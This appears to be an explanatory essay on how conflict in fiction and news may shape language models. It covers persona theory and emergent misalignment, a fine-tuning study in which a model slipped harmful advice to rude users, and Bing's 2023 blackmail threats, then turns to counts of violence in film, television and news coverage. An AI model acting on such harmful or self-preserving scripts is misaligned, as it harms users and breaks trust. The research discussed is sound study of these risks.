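# Conflict, villains and bad news in the text that language models learn from

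## How a language model learns characters from stories and reports

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it to make these predictions on a very large collection of writing, called the training corpus, which includes web pages, novels, screenplays, news articles, forum threads and computer code. Much of that writing is about conflict and misfortune. Novelists set their characters against each other, and news editors give more space to a crash than to an ordinary day on the roads, so their work presents a lopsided picture of human life.

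Companies now deploy language models as assistants that send email, run code and handle money. People who work on AI safety worry that if the training text makes betrayal look like the usual outcome of a quarrel, or an attack on humans look like a machine's usual response to the threat of shutdown, an assistant might act the same way. This worry combines several claims about writing, training and behaviour, and each needs its own evidence.

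### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or emojis. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given the n tokens so far, called the context, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage, so a next-token predictor also implicitly ranks entire stories by likelihood. Saying that a model "expects" an event means only that it gives a high probability to text in which the event happens.

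Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The developer shows the model passages from the corpus and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that its predictions improve. A model that has only gone through pretraining is called a base model. It continues documents, and it treats a request as the beginning of one. Some of this behavior survives later training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave the words "Please write me a poem about cats", without the formatting that normally marks a user's message, to Claude Opus 4.6, a finished assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. The model did not write a poem but continued the line as if it were a stray field in a programmer's notebook file.

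### Why prediction calls for models of people

Some text is predictable from grammar and facts. Text about people mostly isn't, unless the predictor keeps track of who wants what. Marks and colleagues print a short story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, David has been quietly pursuing the same job, and he writes a lukewarm reference that spoils her chances. A plausible continuation has to respect David's ambition, Linda's ignorance of it, and the taste of whoever is telling the story. (That the story turns on a betrayal is suggestive, but one sample chosen to illustrate another point says nothing about how often a base model would have let David help her.)

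Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the general argument. Suppose that each writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I on the strength of them, and then produces an utterance U. The corpus records only the utterances, whose distribution is

p(U) = Σ p(U | I) p(I | B, D) p(B, D),

with the sum running over all the hidden beliefs, desires and intentions. A predictor that can work backwards from the first half of a document to the likely state of its author will do better on the second half. Training never names these hidden states, yet it rewards whatever internal machinery helps to infer them.

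Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed a set of propositions A, one third believed a different set B, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no author labels, and trained a small neural network to predict them. The encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent, but the network's own articles reflected the separate types of author. Of these articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an author who believed both sets. A linear classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state of A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

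He found the same pattern in a 2017 experiment on real text by Radford and colleagues. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings, and a single unit came to indicate, with 92% accuracy, whether the reviewer liked the product. Holding that unit at its highest or lowest value made the generated reviews strongly positive or strongly negative.

Andreas claims only that models sometimes infer partial and approximate versions of these states. His paper opens with a model's self-contradictory account of someone who never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, though her mother always made it for her. Still, the encyclopedia example applies to villains and bad news. A model trained on text full of murderers need not blend murderous traits into every character. It can write a murderer well when the context points to one, and a dentist when the context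 points to a dentist.

### From many characters to one assistant

A persona is a character with consistent traits that a model can write as or act as. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) refine this definition by requiring only the values to stay constant. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because persona and situation together predict the behaviour.

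An assistant begins as a persona that a base model produces when its input is formatted as a dialogue. The developer gives the model a transcript in which a user asks questions and a character called the Assistant answers them helpfully, then adds a new question and lets the model predict the Assistant's next line. Early systems did little more than this. Developers now add a later stage called post-training, in which they adjust the model's parameters on such dialogues by training it to imitate good answers and rewarding the responses they prefer.

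Shanahan and his co-authors propose that a language model's behaviour is best described as role play. The model does not settle on one character. At any moment its context is compatible with many characters, and each new line rules some of them out. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the answerer never picks an object. If a user asks the model to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well. The possible characters come from the training text, and they name novels, screenplays, biographies, interviews and newspaper articles among the sources. They describe the base model and leave open how post-training affects this behaviour.

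Marks and colleagues propose a persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters (real people, fictional characters, real and fictional AI systems) and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to individuate minds in language models, describes this as a change from fleeting roles to a single privileged persona. Under the persona selection model, every training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Training a model to insert security holes into code without being asked raises the probability that the Assistant is the sort of person who would do that, and such a person may also wish people harm. Models trained this way do express such wishes in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect disappears when the user's messages in the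 same training examples openly ask for insecure code, as the account predicts, because the Assistant is then doing what the user asked rather than showing malice.

Studies of models' internals also fit this account. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to the traits evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. In the open model OLMo-3, usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though humour barely emerged even by the end. Directions taken from early checkpoints still changed the behaviour of the fully post-trained model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotion is as readable in the internals of base models as in those of their instruction-trained versions. Both results show that representations of traits and emotions exist before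 post-training. They are weaker evidence that an assistant is only a selection from those representations, and Marks and colleagues themselves warn that representations carried over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to find.

### A hypothesis with rivals

The persona selection model remains a hypothesis, and its proponents say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains. They set out a range of alternatives that differ over where an assistant's goals reside:

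- The "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, credits the underlying model with alien goals of its own and treats the Assistant as a mask.
- The "operating system" view says that the model only runs the simulation and that all the goals belong to the characters in it.
- On the "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism for switching between personas, which can serve an end that no single persona has.
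- The "narrative" view holds that the model simulates a whole story with the Assistant in it, and the story may be one in which a decent character goes bad.

One experiment shows how hard it is to tell the shoggoth, narrative and operating system views apart. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message announcing a coin flip, and let the model complete the sentence. Heads would lead to a harmless probability problem, and tails to a program for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while the base model typically stayed near even odds over many variants of the test. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected what it wrote as the user, which should not happen if the model purely predicts documents. But all three views can explain this result after the fact, so they need sharper tests. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions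 that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) frames one such test as the question of how much of a finished assistant's behaviour researchers can work out by questioning its base model.

The evidence that persona selection has most trouble explaining comes from stories. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short synthetic stories about human beings asking each other for advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character who had been insulted began to slip subtly harmful advice into friendly replies. After this training, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. When the training set had no such stories, the figure for rude users was 0.9%. Nothing in the training data was about an AI or the Assistant, so the change is hard to describe as an update on what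 kind of person the Assistant is. The researchers suggest instead that a habit passes from a character to the assistant when the model's internal state is similar in the two situations.

A character's likeness to the assistant mattered a great deal. When helpful and dismissive characters had different quirks, another model, Kimi-K2.6, showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. If that carries over to ordinary fiction, an obvious villain may be less of a problem than a courteous adviser who turns on people when slighted. But it may well not carry over, because the stories were short, nearly plotless and packed together, and the transfer was substantially weaker in a base model when the researchers diluted the stories in a mixture resembling pretraining data.

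### Adversarial scripts

An employee who has just been dismissed usually updates a CV, complains to friends and looks for other work. In a thriller, the same employee copies the client files on the way out or comes back at night with a can of petrol, and people who read thrillers expect this from early in the book.

An adversarial script is a learned expectation that the parties to a situation will deceive, threaten or harm each other. Unlike a villainous persona, it is tied to the situation rather than to a character. An employee may be pleasant until a dismissal gives them a motive to do harm. Shanahan and colleagues give two examples without using the term. A love triangle in the conversation can prompt the model to play the rejected lover, and a threat to an AI system can prompt it to play the machine that attacks humans to save itself. They had in mind Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which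 in February 2023 professed love to one user and threatened another with blackmail. Their account fits those episodes, but they offered it as a way of talking about them and ran no experiment to test whether fiction was the cause.

A model can learn a script without assigning it a high probability everywhere. It needs to have learned the revenge plot to write a thriller or to advise an employer on when to revoke a password, but it would be a problem if it gave that plot a high probability in an ordinary office.

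### Three meanings of "overrepresented"

The complaint that conflict is overrepresented in training data can mean three different things. Some invented figures help separate them. Suppose that one in 10,000 real dismissals ends in violence, compared with one in 20 dismissals described in text.

Violence is then 500 times as common in the text as in life. This is reporting bias, the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. Measuring it requires counting events as well as texts.

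A claim that something is overrepresented relative to other text compares one body of writing with another. For example, thrillers may contain ten times as many violent dismissals per page as personnel manuals, and a corpus may hold more thrillers than a library would. Such a claim does not depend on facts about the world outside the texts, so it can be true even of a genre that matches life exactly.

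The remaining sense is relative to what a model should learn from, which depends on what the model is for, so it can't be settled by counting. A fraud detector might need examples of deceit to be far more common in its training text than they are in life. For a general assistant, the right amount has to be found by experiment, and less is not automatically better. In the 500-billion-token corpus that Minder and colleagues used, an automatic classifier rated documents making up 5.5% of the tokens as harmful. Models trained on those documents alongside short first-person moral commentary later resisted attempts to extract harmful answers better than a model trained without the documents.

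### From events to behaviour

Conflict in stories and news can make an assistant more hostile only if a bias persists through five steps. The example of the dismissed employee can illustrate all five.

1. Events: what people do after losing a job.
2. Texts: what novelists, reporters and everyone else write about dismissals.
3. Corpus: the part of that writing which developers collect, filter and repeat.
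4. Expectations: the probabilities that a trained model gives to the possible continuations of a dismissal scene.
5. Behaviour: what the finished assistant does, say, on reading an email that announces its own replacement.

The tilt toward conflict can disappear or reverse at any step between events and a model's expectations. Reporters may write up only the violent dismissals while thousands of people post job-hunting advice, so the texts as a whole may be less dramatic than the news. A developer may discard most fiction or train on it several times. Genre inference, a model's implicit guess at what kind of document it is continuing, also affects how the corpus shapes its expectations. Like the network trained on the contradictory encyclopedia, a model can learn how likely events are in thrillers without changing the odds it expects in personnel manuals.

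Post-training affects how far a model's expectations shape its behaviour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the directions for evil and sycophancy still worked on OLMo-3 after the stage that trains on preferences between answers, but had less effect. Minder and colleagues wrote a well-behaved persona into about a tenth of the pretraining documents and got a better-behaved assistant, but only if post-training then tied the assistant to that persona. When they used ordinary post-training answers that did not match it, the benefits shrank. Their models had at most 3 billion parameters, and they did not test whether the effects of a badly behaved persona would fade as readily.

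## Why stories need opponents, and how much violence they contain

Novelists and screenwriters are free to invent events, and they choose ones that will hold an audience. An employee who is dismissed and finds a similar job within two weeks gives them little material for a plot. If fiction tilts a language model toward conflict, the tilt starts with this choice of events, which writers make partly because of how plots work and partly out of habit.

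### What conflict does in a plot

In the standard modern account, a plot begins when somebody wants something and meets an obstacle. If a woman is travelling to her sister's wedding and her train runs on time, there is no story. If a flood has closed the line, readers don't know whether she will arrive, and they have to wait to find out. The obstacle creates both the uncertainty and the delay that a plot needs. Neither a lottery draw, which is over in a second, nor a slow post office queue, which has a predictable end, is enough to make a plot.

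Writing handbooks sort obstacles by their source, which may be another person, nature, society or the character's own mind. Hemingway's old man struggles with a marlin. In *Charlotte's Web*, the pig Wilbur faces a society that eats pigs. Neither story needs somebody who sets out to thwart the main character, but such opponents are useful to writers because they can adapt. A flooded railway line stays flooded until the water drops, whereas a jealous cousin can hide the wedding invitation, lie about the date and then turn up at the church. The screenwriting teacher John Truby advises making the hero and the opponent compete for the same goal, since this keeps bringing them into conflict.

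A villain is an antagonist, or opponent, whom the author presents as bad, but not every antagonist is wicked. Inspector Javert hunts the hero of *Les Misérables* out of devotion to the law, and Macduff, who kills Macbeth, is arguably the better man. A text can therefore be full of opposition without containing any malice, which matters for what a model could learn from it.

### The villain's part in a folktale

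The Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp compared a hundred fairy tales for his *Morphology of the Folktale* (1928). He found that the characters changed from tale to tale while their actions hardly did. He called each recurring action a function and listed 31 of them, which come in a nearly fixed order, though no tale has them all. One of the tales he analysed is "The Swan-Geese", which runs like this, with his functions in brackets:

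1. A couple leave home (absentation), having told their daughter to mind her little brother and stay in the yard (interdiction).
2. She forgets and runs off to play (violation).
3. The swan-geese snatch the boy and carry him away (villainy).
4. She finds him gone and sets out after them (departure).
5. An oven, an apple tree and a river of milk each offer to tell her the way if she will eat their plain food. She is too proud, so they tell her nothing (a failed test). A hedgehog shows her the way instead (guidance).
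6. She finds her brother in the hut of the witch Baba Yaga, grabs him and runs (the misfortune is undone).
7. The geese chase them (pursuit). This time she eats what the river, the tree and the oven offer, and they hide the children until the geese have gone (rescue).

Propp thought villainy exceptionally important because it sets the tale moving. If the geese in "The Swan-Geese" didn't take the brother, the girl would come back from her game and find him where she left him. In Propp's scheme, the villain's whole role is to do the initial harm, and to fight and chase the hero. "The Swan-Geese" works without a fight.

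He also allowed a substitute for villainy, which he called lack. Even his scheme, which was built on tales of witches and dragons, therefore does not require a villain. The hero may need a bride, a firebird or water that heals the sick, and much the same journey follows although nobody has done anything wrong.

In *Structural Semantics* (1966), Algirdas Julien Greimas, a Lithuanian semiotician who worked in France, reduced Propp's cast to six roles, arranged in three pairs, which he called actants. In "The Swan-Geese" the subject is the girl, and the object she pursues is her brother. Her parents are the sender, who gives her the task, and the family that gets the boy back is the receiver, who benefits. The hedgehog is a helper. The geese and Baba Yaga are both the opponent, because an actant is a position in the plot that several characters can share. A character can also change positions,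 as the oven does when it withholds help on the girl's way out and gives it on her way home.

An opponent in this sense only has to resist, so the closed railway line would qualify, and so would the girl's pride about food. This makes Greimas's model easy to apply, because an analyst who looks for an opponent will nearly always find one. The model's success therefore does not show that stories need enemies.

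### Why audiences want opposition

Suspense explains why stories have obstacles, but not why so many of those obstacles are people with bad intentions, since a storm would keep readers waiting just as well.

Some evolutionary theorists argue that stories let people rehearse for trouble, so that a reader can meet a liar or an invader without risk and come away with a plan for dealing with one. Carroll, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Graphing Jane Austen*, list this among several proposed functions of literature, along with strengthening a group's shared identity and showing off to potential mates. The rehearsal theory explains villains better than suspense does, but it doesn't fit well with the dangers people now face. Heart disease kills far more Americans than murder does, yet film-makers show little interest in it. A defender can reply that human tastes formed when other people posed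 a larger share of the danger. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test against modern films.

Carroll and colleagues favour an explanation based on moral sorting. They draw on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argues that hunter-gatherer bands stay egalitarian by stigmatising and restraining anyone who tries to dominate the rest. On this view, a novel lets readers do the same at a distance, by recognising the bully and siding with the others against him. The opponent then has to be a person, because readers can't morally disapprove of a natural event such as a flood.

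Alternatively, Steven Pinker suggested in 1997 that the arts may have no function of their own and may be a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. He compared music to cheesecake, and if he is right, people's enjoyment of villains would be a similar by-product.

### How readers describe antagonists

The moral sorting account predicts that antagonists share a profile and that readers dislike them for it. Carroll and colleagues listed about ten characters from each of 202 British novels, from Austen to Forster. They invited academics in English departments and members of mailing lists on Victorian novels to rate characters of their choice. About 519 people completed 1,470 questionnaires on 435 characters from 144 novels.

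Respondents said whether the character was a protagonist, an antagonist or an associate of one or the other. They then rated the character on twelve motives, seven criteria for choosing a mate and five personality traits, and rated eleven of their own emotional responses. The researchers averaged the answers so that each character counted once, and used the majority answer when respondents disagreed about a role.

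They next used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings which tend to rise and fall together, to reduce the twelve motives to five. One, which they called Social Dominance, combines the pursuit of wealth, power and prestige with little interest in helping people outside the family. Another, Constructive Effort, combines education, culture and making things with friendship and helping others. The table gives some of the scores in standardised units, where zero is the average across characters.

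| | Male protagonists | Female protagonists | Male antagonists | Female antagonists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Dominance | −0.03 | −0.26 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Constructive Effort | 0.59 | 0.41 | −0.64 | −0.50 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.52 | −1.13 | −1.19 |
| Openness to experience | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.42 | −0.24 |
| Readers' dislike | −0.37 | −0.47 | 1.38 | 1.21 |
| Readers' interest | −0.15 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

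Antagonists want dominance and little else. They are outgoing, moody and incurious. Female antagonists look for money and rank in a husband, while male antagonists have no particular preferences in a wife. To the researchers' surprise, male protagonists scored below average on reader interest. The researchers suggest that these mild, conscientious men are less fascinating because they lack power. Male antagonists scored higher, which would give novelists some reason to include villains.

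The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the same person assigned each character's role and rated the character's traits. A respondent who had decided that a character was the villain could easily have rated him lower on every trait. Most characters also received few ratings. Elizabeth Bennet, Emma Woodhouse and Jane Eyre accounted for 223 of the questionnaires, and the other characters averaged fewer than three each. Nearly all readers agreed about those three heroines (80 of 81 called Elizabeth a protagonist), but they responded to characters like Heathcliff and Becky Sharp with a mixture of dislike and reluctant admiration.

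The survey also doesn't show how common villains are, because the researchers chose the novels for their popularity, influence and lasting reputation, and respondents chose which characters to rate. The results fit the idea of moral sorting well, but they would look much the same if Victorian novelists had simply learned from each other what a villain is like.

Austen's novels, which supplied 56 of the 435 characters, show antagonism with little violence. Her female antagonists averaged 1.29 on Social Dominance, compared with 0.97 for female antagonists in general. They scheme over marriages and inheritances, and nobody in the six novels commits a murder. Carroll and colleagues conclude that opposition between characters can sustain a novel with hardly any sex or death. A training set made up only of Austen's novels would contain much snobbery and manoeuvring but almost no bloodshed, so a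 count of violent acts would miss most of what her antagonists do.

### Plots without an opponent

East Asian writers have long used a four-part form that does not depend on a contest. Its Japanese name, *kishōtenketsu*, joins the names of the parts: introduction (*ki*), development (*shō*), turn (*ten*) and conclusion (*ketsu*). The form goes back to Chinese four-line verse, and many four-panel comic strips follow it. Teachers often illustrate it with a verse credited to the Japanese poet Rai San'yō. The first line introduces the daughters of a thread merchant in Osaka, and the second gives their ages, sixteen and fourteen. The third turns to warlords, who kill with bows and arrows. In the last line, the merchant's daughters kill with their eyes.

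Nobody in the verse pursues a goal or gets in anybody's way. Readers carry on past the third line because they want to know what warlords have to do with two girls in Osaka. The poet has produced uncertainty and delay by withholding a connection. (He has also used a verb of killing twice in four lines, without a single victim on the scene.)

The American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin attacked the heroic model of fiction in her 1986 essay "The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction". She draws on the writer Elizabeth Fisher's suggestion that one of the earliest human tools was probably a container for gathered food. Le Guin writes that prehistoric people in most climates lived mainly on what they gathered, but the stories were about mammoth hunters because a charging animal and a death are more exciting to hear about than picking wild oats. She proposes that a novel is a kind of bag that holds people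 and things in relation to one another. She accepts that a novel contains struggle but denies that struggle defines it.

Le Guin's oats and mammoths are a good example of reporting bias. She thinks that hunters have taken up too much room in stories, but she concedes that a hunt isn't boring.

Critics who hold that all stories are about conflict can answer these examples by defining conflict broadly. They can call the reader's puzzlement over the warlords a tension, and a quiet character's hesitation a conflict with the self. But "conflict" then means any reason to keep reading, and the thesis is true but doesn't imply that stories need villains. The narrower thesis, that a plot needs somebody working against the main character, is false, as Propp's tales of lack, Hemingway's fisherman and Rai San'yō's verse show. A plot seems to need something missing or unexplained that the author settles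 late, and making an enemy responsible for it is a convention.

Most writing can still follow conventions, and a handful of counterexamples doesn't show how common such plots are. Plenty of Japanese popular fiction has villains. A story that isn't organised around conflict can also contain violence. Toni Morrison told the interviewer Charlie Rose that she had built *Beloved* around memory rather than conflict, and the novel's central memory is of a mother who killed her daughter to keep her out of slavery.

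### Counting violence on the screen

The largest count of violence in fiction covers film dialogue. Babak Fotouhi and three colleagues searched the subtitles of 166,534 English-language films released between 1970 and 2020 for what they called murderous verbs. Gardiner's *New Study Finds That Violent Language in Films Has Increased* reports that they counted lines such as "She killed him" but left out passives, negations, questions and other violence such as stabbing. By this strict measure, 6.97% of the films contained murderous language.

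To measure the trend, the researchers divided the number of verbs formed from "kill" and "murder" by the total number of verbs. *The words in movies are shifting, and it’s not good news* (Dolan, 2025) quotes one of the researchers, Brad Bushman, as saying that such verbs increased 1.7-fold over the fifty years, more than ten times the change in English as a whole. The rise appeared in the speech of both male and female characters, and in both crime and non-crime films.

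Bushman infers that the world of films is far more violent than the real one. That may be true, but his figures can't establish it, because they compare film dialogue with other language and include no count of real killings. The verbs are also an imperfect sign of violence in the films. The filter would seem to count a teenager's complaint that "my mother will kill me", and it would miss a strangling with no dialogue.

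*This is the End*, a study of death in sixty popular drama and action films, found that at least one character died in 95% of them and that death was a central theme in 80%. Popular dramas and action films aren't typical of everything with subtitles, but most of the gap between 7% and 95% probably arises because the first figure is based on a few verbs and the second on deaths of every kind.

The most thorough source on television violence is the *National Television Violence Study*. Researchers at four American universities recorded about 2,700 hours of programmes a year between 1994 and 1997, more than 9,500 programmes in all. They picked programmes at random from 23 broadcast and cable channels to build a composite week for each channel, so that one unusual week could not distort the sample. They left out breaking news, sport channels, game shows, religious programmes and a few other types.

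An act counted as violence if someone used physical force, or credibly threatened to, with the intention of harming a living being. This included cartoon violence but excluded accidents and purely emotional cruelty. Each year more than fifty trained students did the coding, with at least 80% agreement on nearly every measure.

Walsh (1998), in *Study Finds Violence Is Prevalent in Children's TV Shows*, reported when the final volume appeared that six programmes in ten contained violence by this definition. He noted that this clashed with a study financed by the big broadcast networks, which had found a steady decline in violent programmes on network television. The cable industry's trade association had paid for the university study, though an outside council protected its independence. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, since the university team also covered cable channels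 and its six-in-ten figure is a level rather than a trend.

What the violence looked like is at least as interesting as how much there was:

- "Good" characters began nearly 40% of the violent incidents.
- More than half of the incidents involved force that would have killed or disabled a real person.
- About half showed the victim suffering no physical harm or pain.
- About 40% of violent scenes had a humorous setting.
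- Only 15% of violent programmes showed lasting harm to the victim's family, friends or community.

Counting violent acts is therefore a poor way to count villains, because heroes commit so many of them. How the programmes judged their villains is a separate question that also matters for what a model learns from them. The figures on pain also point to a distortion that counting violent acts would miss, which is that television in the 1990s showed a great deal of force but surprisingly few injuries.

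Any total also depends on the unit counted. *Violence Depicted in Superhero-Based Films Stratified by Protagonist/Antagonist and Gender* counted a battle between at least two opponents as one act, but counted each use of a lethal weapon and each death separately, so a ten-minute fist fight and a single gunshot can each count as one act. The television researchers partly avoided this problem by using incidents, scenes and whole programmes as units.

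### Film deaths and real deaths

Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *Misrepresentation of Overall and By-Gender Mortality Causes in Film*, compared the causes of 68,535 film deaths with American death records for 2021. The film deaths came from Cinemorgue, a website where fans record how actors have died on screen. A program sorted these deaths by cause, searching the fans' short descriptions for words such as "heart attack".

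By their figures, heart disease caused 20% of real deaths and about 1% of the film deaths to which they could assign a gender. Suicide caused 1.4% of real deaths and 4% of those in films. They conclude that films also overrepresent accidents, but this seems true only relative to other leading causes. Accidents make up about 2% of all film deaths and 6.5% of all recorded ones. Heart disease, stroke, suicide and accidents together account for a third of real deaths and about 7% of film deaths. Most of the remaining film deaths fall under "other", which covers murder, battle and everything else outside the leading causes.

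Beauregard and colleagues do not count homicides separately, so their data can't be used to calculate a murder rate for films. Fans are also more likely to record a spectacular death than a quiet one, and the site covers films from many countries since 1895. But the shortage of heart attacks is so large that these problems probably explain only part of it.

American death records show about 26,000 homicides in 2021, which is 7.8 per 100,000 people and less than 1% of all deaths. If every film followed twenty people for a year, roughly one film in 640 would include the murder of one of them at that rate. In the subtitle study, about one film in fourteen contained murderous language, which is about 45 times as many.

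The ratio is only a rough indication, because it depends on the invented cast and time span and compares talk of killing with actual killing. The same calculation is more reliable for deaths from any cause, because *This is the End* counted events rather than words. At the 2021 American death rate, at least one character would die in about 20% of films, compared with 95% in the sample. Film characters are generally younger than the population, so the true gap is probably wider.

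Violence in films can track real trends. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Rise in Gun Violence in Top U.S. Movies* describes gun violence in leading films growing in parallel with gun homicides among young people. This doesn't show which influences the other. Film-makers may be responding to events, audiences may be imitating films, or something else may be driving both. Films can also greatly exaggerate how common murder is even if the amount they show rises and falls with the real rate.

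### Crime, romance and children's stories

Genres differ most in what they require. A murder mystery needs a killing, while a romance needs only something that keeps two people apart, such as a misunderstanding, a difference in rank or one character's fear of being hurt. Carroll and colleagues' ratings of Austen show how gentle a love story can be. Readers felt less sorrow for her protagonists than for the average character, although protagonists across the whole set of novels drew more than average. But Austen is a single, much admired author, and her scores can't represent modern romance novels, some of which have gangsters as heroes.

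Genre labels separate violent films from nonviolent ones less cleanly than one might expect. *This is the End* found no difference between dramas and action films on most of its measures. Those measures cover whether death occurs and what part it plays in the story, so action films may well contain many more deaths per film.

Children's fiction isn't always gentle either. Walsh reports that many of the children's programmes in the television study contained violence that the researchers thought especially likely to encourage aggression in young viewers. "The Swan-Geese", which Russian parents still read to small children, is about a kidnapping. The witch goes unpunished and nobody dies, so a count of killings would score the tale at zero even though its villains include a flock of geese.

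There seems to be no count of killings or villains in books close to the scale of the film and television work. Practical reasons probably explain much of this. Subtitles are free, short and dated, while most recent novels are in copyright and take a human coder many hours. Novelists also tend to put violence in narration, often in indirect wording that a search for "she killed" will miss. The Victorian survey covers hundreds of characters in books, but it records what they are like rather than how often they hurt anyone.

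Film and television therefore have to stand in, but they are an uncertain guide, because violence may well take up a smaller share of the words in a novel than of the minutes in a film. A novelist can spend fifty pages on what a character thinks about a quarrel. The text that language models are trained on also contains films only in reduced form, as subtitles, screenplays, reviews and plot summaries. A stabbing without dialogue does not appear in the subtitles, while a plot summary may report the stabbing and leave out the hour of conversation before it.

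## Why news reports more harm than good

Reporters choose from far more events than they have room to cover. If one dismissed employee sets fire to a warehouse on a day when thousands of others simply go home, newspapers will probably report only the fire. An editor has to decide to cover an event, someone has to write a headline for it, and readers have to click on it. Bad news can gain an advantage over good news at each of these stages, and it already has one before an editor is involved.

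People notice bad events more readily than good events of the same size, select them more often and give them more weight. Psychologists call this negativity bias. So a newspaper full of disasters shows negativity bias only if its editors passed over equally large good events.

### Why sudden harm suits a daily newspaper

In 1965 the Norwegian peace researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge proposed twelve properties, which journalism scholars now call news values, that help an event become foreign news. They argued that an event is more likely to be reported if it is large, unexpected or easy to interpret, if it involves powerful countries or famous people, or if it is bad. Strength in one property can make up for weakness in another, so an earthquake in a remote country has to kill many people to get as much coverage as a president's minor car crash.

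One of the properties Galtung and Ruge listed was frequency, meaning how well the time an event takes matches the publishing cycle. A daily paper favours events that begin and end within about a day, which destruction does far more often than construction. They compared the years it takes to bring up a child with the moment in which an accident can kill an adult, and building a house with the fire that burns it down. Harmful events are therefore more likely to be reported even when an editor doesn't prefer bad news. Galtung and Ruge added that people agree more readily on what counts as bad than on what counts as good, that bad events fit expectations many readers already hold, and that bad events are more surprising in a society that takes progress for granted.

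Slow improvement, by contrast, gives reporters nothing to write about on an average day. If a disease's death rate falls by 2% a year, it halves in about 35 years, but the average daily fall is less than 0.006%. Ritchie (2019), in *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, described news coverage as a snapshot of single events, most of them negative, in which lasting progress does not appear. Our World in Data's 2025 update gives the example of childhood cancer, deaths from which have fallen steeply over fifty years. American crime has also fallen a great deal since 1993, but the decline was not a single event that a newspaper could report, as each crime was. In 23 of the 27 surveys that the polling company Gallup has run since then, most respondents said that crime had risen over the past year.

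Galtung and Ruge used only Norwegian coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, so their evidence couldn't show that newspapers prefer crises to peaceful events. The British journalism scholars Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill tested Galtung and Ruge's list of news values on more than a thousand stories in three British national newspapers and published a revised list of ten in 2001. It has separate entries for bad news and good news, and it includes celebrity and entertainment, two subjects the original list had handled poorly. In 2017, after also examining stories shared on Facebook and Twitter, they extended the list to fifteen values, with separate entries for conflict and drama.

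Good events can also make the news. Harcup and O'Neill's examples include rescues and cures, which, like disasters, can happen on a particular day. But somebody must first have been in danger or ill, so these stories still involve something bad, such as a flood or a tumour.

Harcup and O'Neill recognised that some of the properties in lists of news values may describe how journalists wrote up an event rather than why they chose it, because scholars compile the lists from printed newspaper stories. A confused fight outside a pub can become a clear case of attacker and victim in print. To measure how strongly editors select for harm, researchers need to count the events themselves.

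### Which deaths reach the news

Deaths are a good test because governments count nearly all of them. Our World in Data, a research publication based in Oxford, compared what Americans died of in 2023 with the causes of death covered that year by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. The comparison included twelve leading causes of death, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. These fifteen causes accounted for 76% of all deaths. An article counted only if it mentioned a cause several times, which excluded most obituaries.

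The table gives some of the results for the *New York Times*. The coverage shares for homicide and terrorism are approximate, calculated from the published ratios.

| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of coverage | Coverage relative to deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% | about one tenth |
| Cancer | 27% | 4.1% | about one seventh |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 9.7% | about 1.2 times |
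| Homicide | under 1% | about 42% | 43 times |
| Terrorism | 0.0007% (16 people) | about 12% | over 18,000 times |

The three outlets made nearly the same choices despite their different politics. Fox News mentioned homicide somewhat more often, and the *New York Times* mentioned terrorism somewhat more often. Acisu (2025) reports in a methods note that a search of more than 200 American news sources gave similar results.

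Some of the ratios are less reliable than they look. The homicide search included words such as "assault", "shooting" and "domestic violence", so it picked up many articles about people who survived. For terrorism, the researchers counted articles about conflicts abroad but only deaths in the United States. Many of those articles were probably about the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 and the war in Gaza that began that month. The figure of 18,000 is therefore a poor guide to how newspapers treat an American death from terrorism.

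The contrast between homicide and heart disease is harder to explain away. By these figures, a homicide received about 450 times as much coverage as a death from heart disease. Even if nine in ten of the homicide articles were about something else, the ratio would still be about 45. Beauregard and colleagues found that films similarly neglect heart disease, though film-makers aren't selecting from real deaths.

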